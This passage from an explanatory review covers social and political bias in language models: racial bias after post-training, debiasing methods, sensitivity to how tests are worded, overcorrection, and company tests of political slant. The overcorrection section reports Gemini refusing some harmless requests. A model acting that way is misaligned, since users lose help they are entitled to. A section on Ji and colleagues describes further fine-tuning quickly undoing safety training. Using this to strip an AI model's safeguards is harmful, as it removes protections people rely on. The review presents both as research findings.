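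Experiments on the activations of a smaller Llama 3 model supported this reading. In the pairing task, the post-trained version represented "black" and "white" mostly as colours, while the base version represented them about equally as colours and as races. When Sun and colleagues replaced these activations with ones from a prompt about race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This edit added information about race, probably so that the model would apply what it had learned about racial stereotypes, whereas the edits in the previous section removed such information to make decisions fairer.

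Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training increases implicit racial bias by making models blind to race. Their results also fit a milder conclusion. If the model reads "black" and "white" as colours, pairing "black" with "revolver" may partly reflect the colour of guns, and pairing it with "guilty" may reflect the old use of black to symbolise evil. This also weakens the most extreme results of Bai and colleagues, which came from the same two words. They still found bias with African and Arab names, but less of it.

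Hofmann and colleagues' results do not depend on an ambiguous word, so they are better evidence that covert racial bias can remain after post-training. However, the newest model they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and none of these comparisons includes a commercial model released in 2026, so it is uncertain whether the latest assistants still show the gap. There is little reason to expect larger size alone to close it, because both Hofmann and colleagues and Bai and colleagues found stronger covert associations in larger models.

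### Where a bias comes from

If a bias comes from pretraining, changing the fine-tuning examples may have only a limited effect. Itay Itzhak and colleagues tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of examples, Tulu-2 and Flan, and measured more than 30 cognitive biases, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable.

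In one study, models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning examples. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds changed some individual scores but not this overall result. Because the study swapped the fine-tuning examples between models, it is a stronger test than comparing finished models, which usually differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But it covers only two pretrained models, and the biases it measured were errors of reasoning, which may have different origins from prejudice against a group.

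Other biases come mostly from later training. Gupta and colleagues found this for most models' tendency to switch to an answer that the prompt hints at. Biases can even arise after training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases when they make repeated choices. A model that hires someone from one group, gets a good result and keeps choosing from that group may never learn that people from other groups would have done as well.

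### Whether the old behaviour returns

Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University studied how easily further training undoes earlier fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), they trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then trained them on examples of the opposite. The models quickly lost the behaviour from the first round of training. Those trained on more examples in that round lost it faster at the start, and the change slowed as they approached their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

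Their theoretical explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing text. Under simplifying assumptions, further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the fine-tuning set is a thousandth the size of the pretraining text, the model loses its fit to the fine-tuning set about a thousand times faster than its fit to the pretraining text.

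Ji and colleagues' result suggests that a company could weaken an assistant's training against prejudice by fine-tuning it for another purpose, though they did not test social bias. The drift comes from further training, so a model whose weights stay fixed won't return to its old behaviour just because people keep using it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found another sign that this restraint can be fragile in *I Can Debias*. They searched three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for the parts of the network whose activity best distinguished biased answers from unbiased ones. These parts held less than 2% of the parameters. Switching them off in a Mistral model reduced the share of ambiguous BBQ questions it answered correctly from 71% to 5%. Switching off randomly chosen parts reduced it only to 63%.

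The measure counts every answer that names a person as a failure, even if the answer goes against the stereotype, so the 95% figure is not the share of answers that were stereotyped. The result does show that the model's "can't answer" responses depend heavily on a small part of the network, which could help developers reduce bias. The team fine-tuned only these parts and reports that the models became fairer on tests unlike the training questions, including tests of implicit bias, while keeping their general abilities.

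### Training models to revise their answers

Two methods from 2026 train or prompt a model to notice a stereotype in its own writing and correct it. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first forced models to start their reasoning with a biased thought, such as the idea that a chief executive has to be dominant. Depending on the model and test, between 11.8% and 32.6% of the continuations included a word like "wait" or "but" that suggested the model was reconsidering. Most of these still reached a biased conclusion.

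Their method, which shares only its name with the older Self-Debias technique, has three stages. First, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer without bias and to correct biased answers it was shown. They then used preference training, but compared responses only from the point where the bias began, so that the model wasn't penalised for the sound reasoning before it. Finally, the model corrected its own answers to unlabelled questions, and they trained it on the corrections that stayed the same over several rounds of revision.

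The model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 77.5 to 81.7. The average on the six that test fairness rose from 74.8 to 78.8. The other two test general reasoning, and one of them improved by more than 9 points. Most of the overall gain came from the first stage, ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples, which alone raised the average to 80.6.

On 1,000 BBQ questions, errors fell from 89 to 26. The training data included 10,000 BBQ examples, so the drop partly reflects practice on similar questions. The improvement on benchmarks not used in training is better evidence of reduced bias. The largest gain, from 52.2 to 65.8, came on a task about credit, while the score on a task based on online comments barely changed.

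Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, borrowed five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype and describes in detail someone who contradicts it. For the claim that women are too emotional to lead, it might describe Jacinda Ardern's conduct as prime minister of New Zealand. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuned models on 500 examples, or had a model revise its first answer using one of the exercises.

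They tested two Llama models and Qwen3.5-27B on five bias benchmarks and compared the results with 11 existing methods. Revision with and without fine-tuning took the top two places on every model. Fine-tuning alone helped modestly. The best results had a mean bias as low as 2%, measured as the distance from an unbiased score, and 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. Several competing methods achieved similarly low bias only by making the model much worse at reasoning.

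Training on gender alone also reduced other kinds of bias by up to 14.8%. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 14.8 percentage points. If bias started at 20, a 14.8% reduction would leave it at about 17, while a 14.8-point reduction would leave it at about 5. The detailed results report reductions relative to the original model, which is consistent with a 14.8% reduction.

Raj and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models process social information differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well. None of their five main benchmarks tests dialect or realistic decisions. Revision may also help less with covert bias, because the model first has to detect the bias. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own biased decisions, it mostly failed to recognise that they were biased.

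### The same stereotype in different words

A model can also look unbiased because of how a test words its questions. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on favourable and unfavourable wordings of the same stereotype, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". On ambiguous BBQ questions, bias was about twice as high on average with the unfavourable wording, and up to four times as high in some categories.

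In questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias score of 28.1 with unfavourable wording and −13.3 with favourable wording. The average of about 7 obscures most of this difference. The opposite signs mean that the model tended to name the disabled person with both wordings, so a stronger stereotype under unfavourable wording only partly explains the gap.

The pattern reversed in a test of requests that invite a harmful answer. Llama 3.2 3B gave a harmful response to 8.8% of favourably worded requests and 3.5% of unfavourably worded ones, probably because post-training had taught it to respond cautiously to openly insulting language, which is absent when the same stereotype is worded as a compliment to the other group.

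Existing instructions against bias often reduced average bias without closing the gap in bias between different wordings of a question. Lim and colleagues had the model consider the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer, and revise its first response. On BBQ, this reduced bias by an average of 93% and the gap by 92%. However, the method requires several extra steps for each answer, and success on BBQ does not show that the model's decisions are fairer.

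### Overcorrection

Tuning a model to avoid stereotypes can also cause new errors. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also started refusing some harmless requests.

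Instructions can overcorrect too. In a 2023 experiment at Anthropic, Deep Ganguli and colleagues asked a large model whether to admit students to a law course, changing only the student's race. Without further instructions, the model slightly disfavoured Black students. When the researchers told it not to discriminate and had it reason before answering, it favoured Black students. The hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found may have a similar cause.

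Feng and colleagues found broader losses in models that had not received the team's training but were told to correct their own biased answers. Qwen3-8B's average over the eight benchmarks fell by 13.5 points, and its score on the task based on online comments fell from 72.4 to 20.6. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BBQ fell from 90.6% to 63.7%. Feng and colleagues attribute such losses to overcorrection and to reasoning that drifts away from the question.

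Llama 3.1 8B also lost 9.5 points in this experiment, although revision was among the best methods for the same model in the tests by Raj and colleagues. Their exercises gave the model specific steps to follow, which may have helped. But the two teams used mostly different benchmarks, so better instructions may not fully explain the difference.

BBQ's disambiguated questions provide a simple check for overcorrection, because "unknown" is a wrong answer to them.

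### Political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias in their assistants, but the two tests measure different things. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which has about 500 questions on 100 topics. The wording ranges from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model grades each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

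OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to neutral on neutral questions but showed more bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions led to more bias than strongly conservative ones.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how often people discuss politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

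Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay arguing that Democrats have the better health policy and one making the same case for Republicans. A Claude model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful and well argued. This tests equal treatment, one of the three standards of neutrality described earlier. The published scores were:

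| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Two competitors' models scored higher than Claude, so the test does not simply favour Anthropic's own. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. In a separate measurement, Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same. Both companies have since replaced the models in these tests, so the scores describe their assistants only as they were in late 2025.

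Ordinary users had judged models less favourably earlier that year, when Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans the responses of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people judged nearly all the models to lean left. Republicans and Democrats both saw this slant, which people perceived as strongest in OpenAI's models. Political slant also contributed to the high failure rate that Forum AI reported for election answers in 2026.

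These results can all be right, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when asked its opinion of a policy. The company tests rely on AI graders, which may share the slant they are meant to detect. The study of users avoids that problem but measures how an answer seems to people, and an accurate answer can seem slanted when the evidence favours one side. The distinction between accuracy and perceived slant matters because Fulay and colleagues found that training on apolitical facts can shift a model's political preferences.

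Westwood and colleagues also found that people saw less slant when the models had been told to be neutral. A short instruction can therefore change how politically slanted a model seems, but a test of perceived slant cannot show whether the more neutral answer was also more accurate.
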